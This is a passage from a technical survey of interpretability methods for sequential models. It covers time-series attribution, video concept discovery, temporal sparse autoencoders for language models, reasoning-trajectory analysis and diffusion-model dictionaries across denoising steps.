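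Naiman and Azencot also applied the method to heartbeat signals, using an LSTM trained to reconstruct normal beats of 140 readings each. A poor reconstruction indicates an abnormal beat. Different patterns reproduced different parts of the beat, such as the minimum near reading 3 and the maximum near reading 103. Principal components alone did not separate these parts.

States predicted by C led to the same classification as the original states in more than 99% of sentiment cases and 97% of heartbeat cases. However, each prediction started from the true previous state, so errors could not accumulate. C also doesn't receive the next word, so it can't predict how that word will change the state. The high agreement therefore doesn't show that C could process a whole review by itself.

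### Why attribution maps confuse times and variables

Attribution maps are meant to show which inputs mattered and when. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) tested them on 70 artificial datasets. Each example contained readings of 50 variables at 50 time steps. The researchers usually planted a signal by adding a constant to certain readings for one class and subtracting it for the other. The altered readings formed a fixed or moving box, or covered only a few variables or a few time steps.

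One study compared ten attribution methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients and several versions of SHAP, on two kinds of LSTM, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer. All the reported networks were more than 95% accurate, but the attribution maps were often little better than random rankings. The choice of network affected the maps' quality more than the choice of method. Most methods found the right time steps but marked nearly every variable at those steps as important.

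Ismail and colleagues leave the exact cause open, but the chain rule suggests part of it. A recurrent network multiplies all the variables at step t by the same matrix W before using them. The gradient for variable i is then

gradient(i,t) = Σₖ W(k,i) g(k,t)

where g(k,t) is the effect on the output of the k-th mixed value at that step. The weights in W stay the same over time, and every variable at step t shares the same g. Suppose there is one mixed value, variables A and B have weights of 1 and 0.8, and g is 5 at an important step and 0.1 elsewhere. The gradients at the important step are 5 and 4, even if only A carries the signal there.

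The maps were more accurate when the researchers treated the series as an image and used an ordinary convolutional network, or when they rearranged it into a single variable. They don't recommend this as a general solution, because it can make the model less accurate and the input much longer.

Their own solution, temporal saliency rescaling, works with any attribution method R:

1. Compute the map R(X) for the input X.
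2. For each time step t, set all variables at t to zero and recompute the map. The time score T(t) is the sum of the absolute changes in the map.
3. At each step where T(t) exceeds a threshold, set one variable i at a time to zero and recompute the map. The variable score V(i,t) is again the sum of the absolute changes.
4. Multiply the two scores to get the final importance, T(t) × V(i,t). Steps below the threshold get zero.

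With 50 steps and 50 variables, rescaling can require more than 2,500 extra maps. For the temporal convolutional network, it raised the plain gradient's area under the precision–recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 on the fixed box and from 0.225 to 0.335 on the moving one. Both rescaled scores are still far below the perfect score of 1.

### What changed when a reading arrived?

A model that updates its prediction at every step allows a more specific question: which new reading caused the latest change? Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, answer it with a score called FIT. Let p(t) be the prediction after all the readings at step t, p(t−1) the previous prediction, and p(S,t) the prediction if only the readings in a set S had arrived. Then

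FIT(S,t) = KL(p(t) ‖ p(t−1)) − KL(p(t) ‖ p(S,t))

The first term measures the total change, and the second measures how much of it S leaves unexplained. Suppose a patient's predicted risk rises from 20% to 60%. If the new heart rate alone would have raised it to 55%, its score is 0.54 bits. If the new blood pressure alone would have raised it to 25%, its score is 0.16 bits. To estimate p(S,t), a generative model fills in plausible values for the other readings.

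FIT scores a reading's importance when it arrives, so it can miss a reading that matters only later. Some tests may not reveal this weakness. On an artificial dataset called State, Tonekaboni and colleagues counted a reading as important only when the hidden state generating the data switched. FIT had an AUROC of 0.80 there, and no other method exceeded 0.57.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, used a version of State in which exactly one variable is important at every step. FIT did worse than several general-purpose methods on precision, the share of marked readings that are truly important. Their own method, Dynamask, did best. It learns a mask value m between 0 and 1 for every reading x and replaces the reading with

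x′ = m x + (1 − m) μ

where μ can be the average of the variable's neighbouring values. If x is 100, μ is 80 and m is 0.25, the new reading is 85. Training looks for a mask that keeps the prediction almost unchanged while preserving as few readings as possible. Dynamask marked 32% of the readings in State as important, close to the true share of one third, while integrated gradients marked 87%.

If a variable stays at the same high level throughout, its moving average μ equals its value x, so the mask has no effect. Dynamask could then treat the variable as unimportant even if its level determines the prediction.

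### How the methods rank now

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) argued that the usual test of explanation methods had favoured the wrong ones. The test removes all the top-ranked readings at once and measures the change in the prediction. If removing one reading raises the predicted risk from 50% to 80% and removing another brings it back to 50%, the test records no change, although both readings matter.

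Their alternative, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), removes readings one by one and adds up the changes:

CPD = Σₖ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁

Here xₖ is the input with the k highest-ranked readings removed, and F gives the probability of each class. In the example, each removal changes both class probabilities by 0.3, so CPD is 1.2.

TIMING itself modifies integrated gradients, which average the gradient while the input grows from zero to its actual values. It keeps random stretches of the series at their original values during this process, so that the model sees partly intact patterns. These results compare it with older methods on predicting deaths in intensive care (the MIMIC-III dataset) and on an artificial dataset called Switch-Feature:

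| Method | MIMIC-III: predictions unchanged after removing 20% of readings (lower is better) | MIMIC-III: CPD, 50 readings (higher is better) | Switch-Feature: recall of the planted signal (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 | 0.434 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.4% | 0.342 | 0.433 |
| Extrmask | 93.2% | 0.204 | 0.745 |
| Dynamask | 97.4% | 0.052 | 0.754 |
| FIT | 99.1% | 0.015 | 0.437 |
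| ContraLSP | 92.1% | 0.013 | 0.851 |

Extrmask and ContraLSP also learn masks. ContraLSP ranks first on two of these measures and last on CPD. Jang and colleagues use integrated gradients alone to show the problem with the usual test. Removing the top 10% of readings ranked by absolute score changed 2.6% of predictions, but the figure rose to 14.5% when they ranked by signed score, so that the removed readings all pushed the prediction in the same direction.

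A ranking that alternates between positive and negative readings can inflate CPD. Replacing readings with zero may also favour methods that start from zero, such as TIMING and integrated gradients. On MIMIC-III with 10% of readings removed, TIMING beat Gradient SHAP by 0.597 to 0.522 when zeros replaced the readings, but the two tied at 0.250 when averages replaced them. On a dataset of boiler readings, TIMING's lead was large with either replacement.

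Newer tests haven't settled how the methods rank. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), the best methods on time series were LIME and RISE, which averages the results of many random masks, but no method closely matched the signal planted in the data. TIMING is good at finding readings that move a classifier's prediction, while learned masks have often been better at recovering a known signal. A planted signal is also an imperfect standard, because a network may reach the right answer without using all of it.

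*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues more broadly that separate scores for each reading can't faithfully explain a model's overall behaviour, because they leave out how the readings depend on each other over time.

### Inputs the network never saw

Removing a reading from a time series requires something to put in its place. In raw units, replacing a heart rate with zero would suggest cardiac arrest rather than a missing measurement. If the prediction changes, the cause may be the loss of the reading or the strange new input. There are several ways to reduce the problem:

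- Repeating the previous reading, as Tonekaboni and colleagues do in one test, keeps the series plausible. But it barely changes a slow-moving variable, which can make that variable look unimportant.
- A generative model can produce realistic replacements, but the explanation then depends on the quality of that model.
- *AnchorMoE* (2026) trains a new classifier on only the top 20% of time steps. The new classifier is used to incomplete inputs, but it may rely on signals that the original ignored.

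*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that rankings of attribution methods in general are highly sensitive to the replacement value. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore score each method, including their own, *GRAIL*, with both realistic and neutral replacements. GRAIL divides a heartbeat into the named waves that cardiologists use, generates a realistic substitute for each missing wave, and scores the waves alongside facts such as the patient's age. On heartbeat data, its faithfulness score was 0.83 with realistic replacements and 0.37 with neutral ones. On artificial data, the score fell from 0.87 to −0.18. GRAIL uses realistic replacements to build its explanations, so a test with the same kind of replacement is likely to favour it.

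Even with a realistic replacement, researchers must still decide what the test should measure. In *Beyond Sufficiency*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) distinguish sufficient segments, which preserve the prediction when kept, from necessary segments, which change it when removed. During a heart attack, part of the ECG signal rises in some electrodes and often falls in the opposite ones. Either change might be sufficient for a model to detect the attack, but if the model relies mainly on the rise, only the rise is necessary. If the model could use either equally well, removing them one at a time would make both look unnecessary.

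### Appearance and motion in video models

A video classifier might recognise swimming from a person's movements or from the blue water of the pool. Kowal developed a framework for measuring how much static information (such as appearance) and dynamic information (such as motion) a video model encodes.

Pairs of clips can help show whether a unit encodes appearance or motion. Shuffling a clip's frames preserves the appearance of each frame but disrupts the motion. Redrawing the clip in another visual style changes its colours and textures but largely preserves the motion. An analyst can compare a unit's activations for the original and altered versions across many clips. If the activations correlate at 0.9 between the originals and the shuffled copies, but only at 0.2 between the originals and the restyled copies, the unit mostly encodes appearance. The opposite pattern would suggest that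 it encodes motion. Repeating the test at every layer shows where in the network motion becomes prominent. However, the network never saw shuffled clips in training, so a unit may respond to the abrupt cuts between frames.

Kowal also developed a method for discovering concepts in video models and locating each one by its position in the picture, range of frames and layer. The method takes the activations at one layer and groups similar neighbouring vectors, both within a frame and between frames. Each group forms a tube that follows a region through the clip, such as a ball from frame 5 to frame 20. Clustering the tubes from many clips then reveals which ones represent the same concept. Removing a concept's activations and measuring the change in the output tests whether the model uses that concept.

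Repeating this at other layers shows where else a similar concept appears, but the analyst has to match concepts across layers. Kowal's links between concepts at different layers apply to image models, so they don't show how a video model builds the concept of a moving ball layer by layer.

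## How do features persist or change across a text?

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer can go back to earlier tokens through attention, so its activation at one token need not resemble the activation before it. In practice, the two usually have a lot in common. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured how much in two pretrained language models, using texts from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, papers and code. They found that:

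- Activations from later positions occupy more dimensions. The number rises steadily as a text goes on.
- The correlation between two activations a fixed number of tokens apart depends on where in the text they are.
- A weighted sum of the preceding 500 activations can account for up to 80% of an activation's variance.

In an artificial signal whose statistics don't change over time, dimensionality and correlations stayed nearly constant.

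The 80% figure should be interpreted cautiously because the weights are fitted to the activation they explain. A Gemma 2 2B activation has 2,304 entries, so even 500 random directions would capture about 22% of a random vector's squared length. Lubana and colleagues trained a module only to predict activations from their context, and it explained 29% to 40% of the variance, depending on the kind of text. That is still a lot of shared information, which standard sparse autoencoder training ignores.

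### The independence assumption

Over a text of T tokens, a standard SAE minimises

loss = Σₜ ‖h(t) − Dz(t)‖² + λ Σₜ R(z(t))

where R is a sparsity penalty such as the sum of absolute coefficients. Lubana and colleagues interpret this as a search for the most probable coefficients. On this reading, each term of the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability. The squared error describes how likely the activations are given the coefficients. The penalty describes the prior, meaning how likely the coefficients were before anyone saw the activations:

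P(z(1), …, z(T)) ∝ exp(−λ Σₜ R(z(t))) = Πₜ exp(−λ R(z(t)))

The exponential of a sum is a product, so the SAE's prior has a separate factor for each token, which makes the tokens independent under the prior. The factors are also identical, so the typical number of features is the same at token 5 and at token 500. For example, a "plant biology" feature with a coefficient of 2 on ten tokens adds 20λ to the loss whether those tokens form a sentence or are scattered over a page.

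An SAE can produce correlated features despite its prior if the activations are correlated. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) tested how far this happens by measuring how strongly later activations still pointed along a feature's direction after the feature became active. In natural documents, this alignment stayed above its average for at least 512 tokens. In a control text made of sentences from different documents, it fell to about zero well before that. So the persistence depends on the whole document, not only on the words within a sentence.

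They also let the features from the previous token help reconstruct the current activation, which removed only 0.4% to 0.9% of the remaining error. Each past feature could act only along its own direction, so a more flexible correction might remove more. Still, the independence assumption seems to add little reconstruction error, so the reason to change it has to be that other features would describe the text better.

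### How a fixed budget splits nearby activations

Suppose activations lie on a circle, and an SAE has 12 features spaced 30° apart but can use only one at a time. An activation at 14° uses the feature at 0°, and one at 16° uses the feature at 30°. The two activations have a cosine similarity above 0.999 but share no active features. Reconstruction is still reasonable, since the nearest feature captures about 94% of each activation's squared length.

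Lubana and colleagues prove that if an SAE uses at most k features per token and reconstructs activations well, then around any point where activations vary in at least k directions, some neighbouring activations must use different sets of features. Since dimensionality rises through a text, a k that is sufficient at the beginning may be too small later. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens in a real model. BatchTopK eases the problem somewhat because it fixes only the average number of features per token, so it can use more for some tokens than for others.

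### Separating what the context predicts

Temporal Feature Analysis, the remedy that Lubana and colleagues propose, divides each activation into a predictable part and a novel part:

1. It encodes the current activation and all earlier ones with the same dictionary D.
2. An attention module compares the current encoding with the earlier ones and takes a weighted average of them. This gives the predictable code, z_p(t).
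3. It subtracts Dz_p(t) from the activation.
4. An ordinary sparse encoder turns the remainder into the novel code, z_n(t).

The reconstruction is D(z_p(t) + z_n(t)), and the sparsity limit applies only to z_n. The term "predictable" is slightly too strong, because the current activation helps determine the weights in step 2.

To test what the two codes contain, Lubana and colleagues split the activations for each text into slowly and quickly changing components of equal energy. The predictable code had a similarity (CKA) of 0.75 with the slow component and 0.18 with the fast one, and the novel code had almost exactly the reverse. Standard SAEs scored about 0.36 with the slow component and 0.54 with the fast one, so they capture some of both but more of the fast. In 50 artificial stories with clear breaks between events, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar if the tokens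 belonged to the same event. The novel codes and standard SAE features showed little of this pattern.

Some of the smoothness comes from the averaging. The averages at two neighbouring tokens cover almost the same earlier tokens, so they will be similar unless the attention weights change sharply. A running average of ordinary SAE features would also be smooth, and would be a useful comparison.

An intervention gives more direct evidence. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B a list of words that followed a random path through a network of nine words, which the model could learn only from the list. They then edited the last activation to represent a different word in the network. When they used the predictable code to make the edit, the model's next word changed as the network required for four of the nine words. No other code they tried allowed such edits.

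The method worked best around the middle of the models. At 81% depth in a Llama model, the predictable part no longer dominated. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context they don't need for the next token. If so, the independence assumption may be reasonable in those layers.

### Rewarding agreement between neighbouring tokens

The Temporal SAE of Bhalla and colleagues keeps the ordinary encoder and changes the training objective. It reserves 20% of its features for high-level content, such as the topic, and leaves 80% for details such as grammar. With offsets left out, the loss for a batch is

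loss = ‖h − D_high z_high‖² + ‖h − Dz‖² + αC

The high-level features have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, and the others fill in what is missing. C is a contrastive loss over N pairs of neighbouring tokens:

C = −(1/N) Σᵢ log[exp s(i,i) / Σⱼ exp s(i,j)] + the same with the two tokens' roles exchanged

Here s(i,j) is the cosine similarity between the high-level coefficients of the current token in pair i and those of the previous token in pair j. Suppose a batch has two pairs. If a current token has a similarity of 0.9 with the previous token in its own pair and 0.1 with the previous token in the other pair, its loss term is 0.37. If both similarities are equal, the term is 0.69. Without the comparison with other pairs, the features could minimise the loss by never changing.

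Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs with α = 1 and an average of 20 active features per token. They then used between 1 and 20 of the features to predict a token's part of speech, the MMLU question it came from, and that question's subject. Temporal SAEs clearly beat BatchTopK SAEs on question and subject, and did as well or only slightly worse on part of speech. They also beat Matryoshka SAEs, which are divided into a small group and a full dictionary in the same way but have no contrastive loss.

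Variations on the method show how much the choice of neighbour matters. In Pythia-160m, with probes that used five features, accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points:

| Change to the Temporal SAE | Subject | Question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain penalty on differences between neighbours, without other pairs | −7 | −10 | +1 |
| A random one of the previous two dozen tokens as the neighbour | −2 | +11 | −10 |
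| Half of the features reserved for high-level content | +2 | +9 | −8 |

A more distant neighbour makes the features better at identifying the passage but worse at capturing grammar, so the right distance depends on what the analyst wants to find.

### Learning a timescale for each feature

A Temporal SAE decides in advance which features should be slow. Luo and colleagues let training decide. Their Persistent SAE first computes an ordinary sparse coefficient a(j,t) for feature j at token t. It then updates a running state:

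s(j,t) = r(j) s(j,t−1) + (1 − r(j)) a(j,t)

The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states instead of the coefficients. Each feature j has one learned number, r(j), between 0 and 0.999. If r is 0.1, a single coefficient of 10 produces successive states of 9, 0.9 and 0.09. If r is 0.9, the states are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. A feature gets a high r only if carrying it forward helps to reconstruct later activations.

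Most features were fast. In Pythia-160m, the median r was about 0.13, and 95% of features were below 0.45. The distribution hardly changed when Luo and colleagues started training from different initial values or used sequences of 32 to 512 tokens. Features were generally slower in larger models, with a median r of 0.34 in Pythia-12B.

Even the slow features retain their state only briefly by this measure. Examples from Gemma 2 2B, for topics such as cosmology and ethnic conflict, had values of r from 0.77 to 0.92, so their states halve in roughly three to eight tokens. Such a feature has to activate repeatedly to follow a topic for a page, and its state mainly bridges the gaps between activations.

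### Explaining a whole turn or passage

Another solution is to explain a whole turn of a conversation instead of a single token. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average the activations over each turn and train an otherwise ordinary SAE on the result. Averaging largely cancels out details that vary from token to token, but preserves a topic or tone that affects many tokens. They recorded the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as it processed a collection of chatbot conversations. In one conversation, the chatbot had wrongly said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had active features for incorrect answers to digit puzzles, whereas the per-token SAE had features for digits and arithmetic but none for the mistake.

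Der and colleagues picked that example by hand, but they also ran tests on 2,000 turns. In one test, a language model compared lists of feature descriptions with a structured summary of the turn and chose the more complete list, which came from the turn-averaged features in 88% of comparisons. In another, the model had to pick the right turn from ten candidates. It succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with the strongest per-token features. A turn-averaged SAE is thus better for summarising a response but worse for finding what distinguishes it from others.

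Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, apply the same idea to chunks of 32 to 512 tokens of ordinary text. They also ask what the SAE should reconstruct. If μ_A and μ_B are the average activations of two neighbouring chunks, and f is the SAE, the main losses are

Mean-Chunk = ‖f(μ_A) − μ_A‖²

Cross-Chunk = ½ (‖f(μ_A) − μ_B‖² + ‖f(μ_B) − μ_A‖²)

Mean-Chunk only enlarges the unit of text. Cross-Chunk has to predict the neighbouring chunk, which the model processes separately, so information shared by both chunks is more useful than wording found in only one. A third version, Joint-Chunk, combines both objectives.

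### One passage with four subjects

Luo and colleagues joined one sentence each on biology, physics, business ethics and politics into a single passage and recorded Gemma 2 2B's activations at layer 12. For each method, they measured the similarity between every two tokens after subtracting the passage's average. A method that tracks the subject should give high similarity within a sentence and low similarity between sentences. The differences were:

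| Representation | Average similarity within a subject minus between subjects |
|---|---|
| Persistent SAE, states of the slowest 1% of features | 0.57 |
| Temporal SAE, high-level features | 0.14 |
| Persistent SAE, the same slow features without the running state | 0.03 |
| BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs | almost no visible pattern |

They report that the predictable code from Temporal Feature Analysis also separated the subjects less clearly than the Persistent SAE did.

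The increase from 0.03 to 0.57 shows that the running state accounts for nearly all of the effect. Any running average makes tokens in the same sentence more alike, so the comparison with the Temporal SAE, which has no such average, is not quite fair. The comparison also covers only one passage. But the same features did well on a larger set of joined MMLU texts, where a small share of the slowest features predicted the current subject almost as well as features chosen using the subject labels.

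Bhalla and colleagues had tested a Temporal SAE on a similar passage, made up of a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. The most active features changed clearly at the boundaries, but some stayed active in later, unrelated parts. A Temporal SAE encodes each token separately, so these features probably stayed active because the model's activations still contained the earlier topic. With a Persistent SAE, an analyst would have to check whether the cause was the model's activations or the SAE's own running state.

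In a text that moved from programming to medicine, news and mathematics, Wang and colleagues found that Cross-Chunk's top features were mostly active in the relevant part. The token-level SAEs also activated features whose descriptions belonged to other subjects. The comparison follows just five features per SAE, so it only illustrates the difference. If the whole text were one turn, a turn-averaged SAE would give a single list of features for all four subjects, without showing where each begins. A chunk-level SAE can locate a change only to within a chunk.

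### What the methods give up

Luo and colleagues trained all the token-level methods on about 500 million tokens, with 16,384 features each. On Gemma 2 2B, they explained the following shares of the variance:

| Method | All coefficients | Only the 20 largest per token | Trainable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 72.9% | 71.7% | 76 million |
| Matryoshka SAE | 70.7% | 69.4% | 76 million |
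| Temporal SAE | 70.2% | 68.1% | 76 million |
| Persistent SAE | 72.5% | 68.9% | 76 million |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 62.3% | 29.4% | 1,112 million |

Temporal and Persistent SAEs have few drawbacks. The main drawback of a Persistent SAE is that its decoder uses about 560 non-zero states per token, although most are small remnants of earlier coefficients. Its slow features are also harder to explain than its fast ones from the tokens where they are active. Descriptions written by a language model predicted the activity of fast features with a score of 0.89, compared with 0.79 for slow features.

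Temporal Feature Analysis looks much worse here than in the original paper, where it explained as much variance as the best standard SAE. Lubana and colleagues trained it on a billion tokens, twice as many as were used here. Its attention module has over a billion weights, so it may simply need more data. But its predictable code is dense in both studies, with thousands of active features, which makes it hard to read.

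Averaging over a turn discards far more information. The turn-averaged SAE reconstructed average activations with a normalised error of 0.097, but its error on single tokens was 1.8, worse than the error of 1 that an SAE would get by always returning zero. Der and colleagues also trained a nested version, in which half of the features reconstruct the average and the full set reconstructs each token. Its error was 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on single tokens, the latter close to the per-token SAE's 0.162. However, the nested version did worse than the turn-averaged one in the comparisons of descriptions, and worse than the per-token SAE in most of them.

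### How Temporal SAEs did in later tests

Later papers give mixed evidence about the Temporal SAE. For Gemma 2 2B, Luo and colleagues confirmed that the SAE's high-level features change more smoothly than its low-level ones, by about as much as Bhalla and colleagues had reported. For Pythia-160m, they found the opposite. The high-level features had a smoothness score of 0.18 and the low-level features 0.11 (lower is smoother), compared with 0.09 and 0.17 in the original paper. The two groups also did not differ clearly in how long their signals lasted in the model's activations.

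Wang and colleagues trained a Temporal SAE on Qwen3.5-9B-Base and asked a language model to judge 1,000 randomly chosen features. A feature counted as high-level if one concept explained most of its strongest examples and no rule about wording did. By this definition, 16.8% of the Temporal SAE's features were high-level, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK and 34.8% for Mean-Chunk. The contrastive loss applies to only a fifth of the Temporal SAE's dictionary, which may limit its effect on this count. Chunk-level features may also have an advantage because they respond to averages over a passage, so a simple rule about words is less likely to explain their examples.

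Another test was to pick out, from 749 candidates, a passage that came from the same document as a given passage but shared very few words with it. The right passage was in the top five 77% of the time with Cross-Chunk and 64% with the Temporal SAE, the best of the token-level SAEs.

The largest difference was in detecting backtracking, where a text abandons one plan and tries another. Wang and colleagues chose a backtracking feature in each SAE, then removed words such as "wait" from the test passages while keeping the change of plan. Mean-Chunk's feature still detected backtracking in 66% of these passages, while the features from both token-level SAEs detected it in less than 5%. With the original wording, the Temporal SAE had the highest detection rate of any SAE across five kinds of reasoning.

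A combined score averages how often a feature is detected without the cue words and how often passages containing only the cue words are correctly rejected. A feature that was never active would score 50%, so neither the Temporal SAE (26%) nor BatchTopK (47%) is useful by this measure. Versions of Joint-Chunk scored 59% to 64%, which is better but still modest.

These comparisons don't test exactly the same Temporal SAE. Bhalla and colleagues' formula gives the two reconstruction terms equal weight. Both later groups gave the high-level term a quarter of the other's weight, and Wang and colleagues also made the contrastive loss more sensitive to differences in similarity. Either change could affect which features the SAE learns.

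### Is meaning smooth over tokens?

Bhalla and colleagues assume that high-level content stays roughly constant between nearby tokens, while grammar changes quickly. Der and colleagues disagree about what this means for features, because in their experience conceptual features in a per-token SAE often activate at scattered positions. If so, a loss that rewards smoothness could miss many of these features, whereas an average over the turn would not. Der and colleagues don't report how common such features are.

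In the Persistent SAE, the states of slow features are very smooth, with scores of 0.05 in Pythia and 0.03 in Gemma. But the coefficients that feed these states score 0.21 and 0.26, which is rougher than the average feature in a standard SAE. Slow features are active more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, and fast features at nouns. The features that best track the subject of a text therefore seem to be active intermittently.

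Intermittent feature activity in a Persistent SAE can't show whether features persist across a text, because the SAE doesn't have to activate a feature at every token if its running state carries the feature forward. Similarly, a Temporal SAE has smooth features partly because its loss rewards smoothness. The results for standard SAEs are more neutral, and they show that the signal along a feature's direction remains elevated for hundreds of tokens after the feature has been active.

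Both sides could be right if the information persists but features detect it only at some tokens. Suppose a feature needs a signal of at least 1 to become active, and the topic contributes 0.8 at most tokens and 1.3 at commas. The feature would be active only at commas, even though the topic is present throughout. A limit of 20 active features per token has a similar effect, because features for details of the current word can displace a moderately strong topic feature. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing where a standard SAE's conceptual features are active with the strength of their signal at every token.

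A signal can stay steady while its meaning changes. In the conversations Lampinen and colleagues studied, a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers reversed as the model took on a role. A smooth feature along that direction would not reveal the change. The Jacobian lens also favours directions with steady effects, so its agreement with a smooth feature is weaker evidence than it might seem.

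### Activations during written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can produce thousands of tokens, and researchers have begun to treat the activations along this text as a path. Two common measures are speed, the distance between successive activations, and curvature, how sharply the path turns. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work finding that such measures contain information about whether the reasoning succeeds that the final activation alone does not. Reasoning steps also follow distinct paths, which become more structured at deeper layers.

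Models write more when a problem is hard, and a longer text gives a longer path. That path would probably also occupy more dimensions, given what Lubana and colleagues found in ordinary text. A model could therefore appear to process hard problems differently when it is only writing more about them.

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) corrects for answer length. It estimates each problem's difficulty statistically, removes the part of each path measure that length predicts, and then relates the remainder to difficulty. For example, if 1,000-token answers have an average path length of 2,000, one with a path length of 2,300 counts as 300 above expectation. The study compares reasoning models with matched models trained only to follow instructions.

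After the correction, the two kinds of model still differed, most clearly in competitive programming. The relationship between difficulty and the shape of the path was weaker in other subjects. It tended to be stronger where the written text included changes of strategy or monitoring of uncertainty. The performance of a linear probe at predicting a problem's difficulty from the activations did not follow the same pattern, so the path seems to contain information that the probe misses. These correlations don't show that the shape of the path affects the answer.

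Other studies differ in how much of the grid they examine. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) follows the final layer during reasoning in law, science, code and mathematics, and tests whether a learned function can predict where a path ends without following all of it. It compares an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, so the two differ in version as well as size. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) measures change from token to token and from layer to layer. It then maps the difference between correct and incorrect answers at every layer and relative position, because averaging over the whole path can hide a change confined to a few layers or steps. Its main examples are Qwen3-0.6B as the reasoning model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the comparison. These come from different developers and differ more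 than tenfold in size, so a contrast between them can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Comparing correct and incorrect answers from the same model avoids that problem, although the incorrect ones may still come from harder questions.

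## What changes over denoising steps and repeated loops?

Diffusion models and looped transformers run the same weights many times to produce one output, so each layer has a different activation on every pass. If a four-layer block runs 16 times, layer 3 performs the 3rd, 7th, 11th and so on up to the 63rd of the 64 layer computations. The layer number still identifies the weights, but an analyst also has to give the pass to identify a stage of the computation.

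A looped transformer passes its internal state from one loop to the next, whereas a diffusion model passes only the partly denoised image between steps and recomputes its activations at each one.

### When layout and style become readable

At each denoising step, a text-to-image diffusion model estimates the noise in the current draft, and a fixed rule uses that estimate to produce a slightly cleaner draft. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) followed this process in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 50 steps. They write t = 1 for pure noise and t = 0 for the finished image.

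They trained separate SAEs at t = 1.0, 0.5 and 0 on what a block adds to the activations at each position in the image. To label the features, they generated images from 40,000 prompts and had vision models outline the objects. They labelled a feature "dog" if the area where it was active matched the outlines of dogs closely enough. With these labels, they could predict where each object in a new prompt would appear.

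During the first step, the predicted and actual areas had an average overlap (intersection divided by union) of about 0.26 in the network's middle block. Two areas of equal size with this overlap would share about 41% of their area. The network's estimate of the finished image showed nothing recognisable then. By t = 0.5, prediction accuracy had levelled off, which suggests that the layout was mostly settled.

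The early result is partly explained by the sampling rule used, DDIM, which normally adds no new noise during sampling, so the starting noise and the prompt together determine the whole image. The information is therefore present in some form from the start, and the finding is that a simple method can already read part of it.

Tinaz and colleagues also tested whether changing the features changes the image. To move an object into one quarter of the image, they added the directions of its features inside that quarter and subtracted them elsewhere. To change the style, they added the direction of a feature such as "cartoon" across the whole image.

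| Stage | Range of t | Successful layout edits | Successful style edits | Average gain in similarity to the style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.0 to 0.6 | 80% | 69% | 0.007 |
| Middle | 0.6 to 0.2 | 35% | 93% | 0.021 |
| Final | 0.2 to 0 | 23% | 78% | 0.006 |

An object would land in the correct quarter 25% of the time by chance. A style edit counted as successful if the image's CLIP similarity to the target rose at all, so random changes might succeed about half the time. The size of the gain is therefore more informative than the success rate, and it was about three times as large in the middle stage as in the others. Early-stage style edits mostly rearranged the picture, and final-stage edits altered only fine texture.

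The strength of the layout edits also varied, from 4,000 in the early stage to 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the final stage. The middle edits visibly distorted the image, so they probably did not fail only because they were too weak, but better-tuned edits might have moved more objects. In the style comparison, the researchers chose the style features at t = 0.5 and matched them to features of the other SAEs by their word labels, so an early edit could fail because the match was poor.

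### Dictionaries that cover many steps

A single dictionary for all steps avoids this matching, but it has to represent activations that change as the noise disappears. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a time-aware SAE for diffusion transformers. According to *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026), it scales and shifts the SAE's input by amounts that depend on the denoising step. This can correct for a feature that is weak early and strong late. But if the scale and shift act on each entry of the input separately, they can't correct for basis mismatch between steps.

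*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval et al., 2026) instead gives each feature a different direction at each step. It samples six evenly spaced steps from a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and reconstructs the activations at all six from one list of coefficients. This resembles a crosscoder with denoising steps in place of layers.

Training such a dictionary directly on the activations has a drawback. A linear rule can predict about 67% of the variance at each later step from the previous sampled step, so many features would describe what carries over instead of what changes. Yeung and colleagues therefore subtract the prediction:

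r(i) = a(i) − [W(i)a(i−1) + b(i)]

Here a(i) is the rescaled activation at the i-th sampled step, and W(i) and b(i) define the linear rule. Suppose an object appears at the third step with a strength of 2 and stays, so its activations are 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2. If the rule predicts no change from one step to the next, the residuals are 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, and the feature needs to represent only the moment when the object appeared. Applying the rule forwards recovers the full trajectory.

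One experiment tested whether features record when something changed. The prompt was switched, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps, and a classifier had to identify the step from the change in the SAE's coefficients. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

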